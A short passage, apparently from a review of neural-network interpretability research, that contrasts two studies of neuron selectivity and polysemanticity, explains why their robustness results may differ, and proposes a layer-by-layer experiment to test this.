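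The results may differ because the two studies changed different parts of the network. Leavitt and Morcos altered selectivity throughout the network while training it on labelled images. Zhang and colleagues compared output features that the network had learned without labels, then trained only a linear classifier on them. Specialised features at the output may make a simple classifier less sensitive to noise, while specialised neurons in earlier layers may leave too few neurons carrying each feature. Researchers could test this by applying the selectivity penalty to only the final features, then to only the earlier layers, and evaluating both networks on the same noisy images.

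In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, separated features also did better than mixed ones when the training labels were wrong. But wrong labels disturb what the classifier learns, not a trained network's neurons or inputs, so this result is only weak evidence on whether polysemantic neurons are more sensitive to perturbation.
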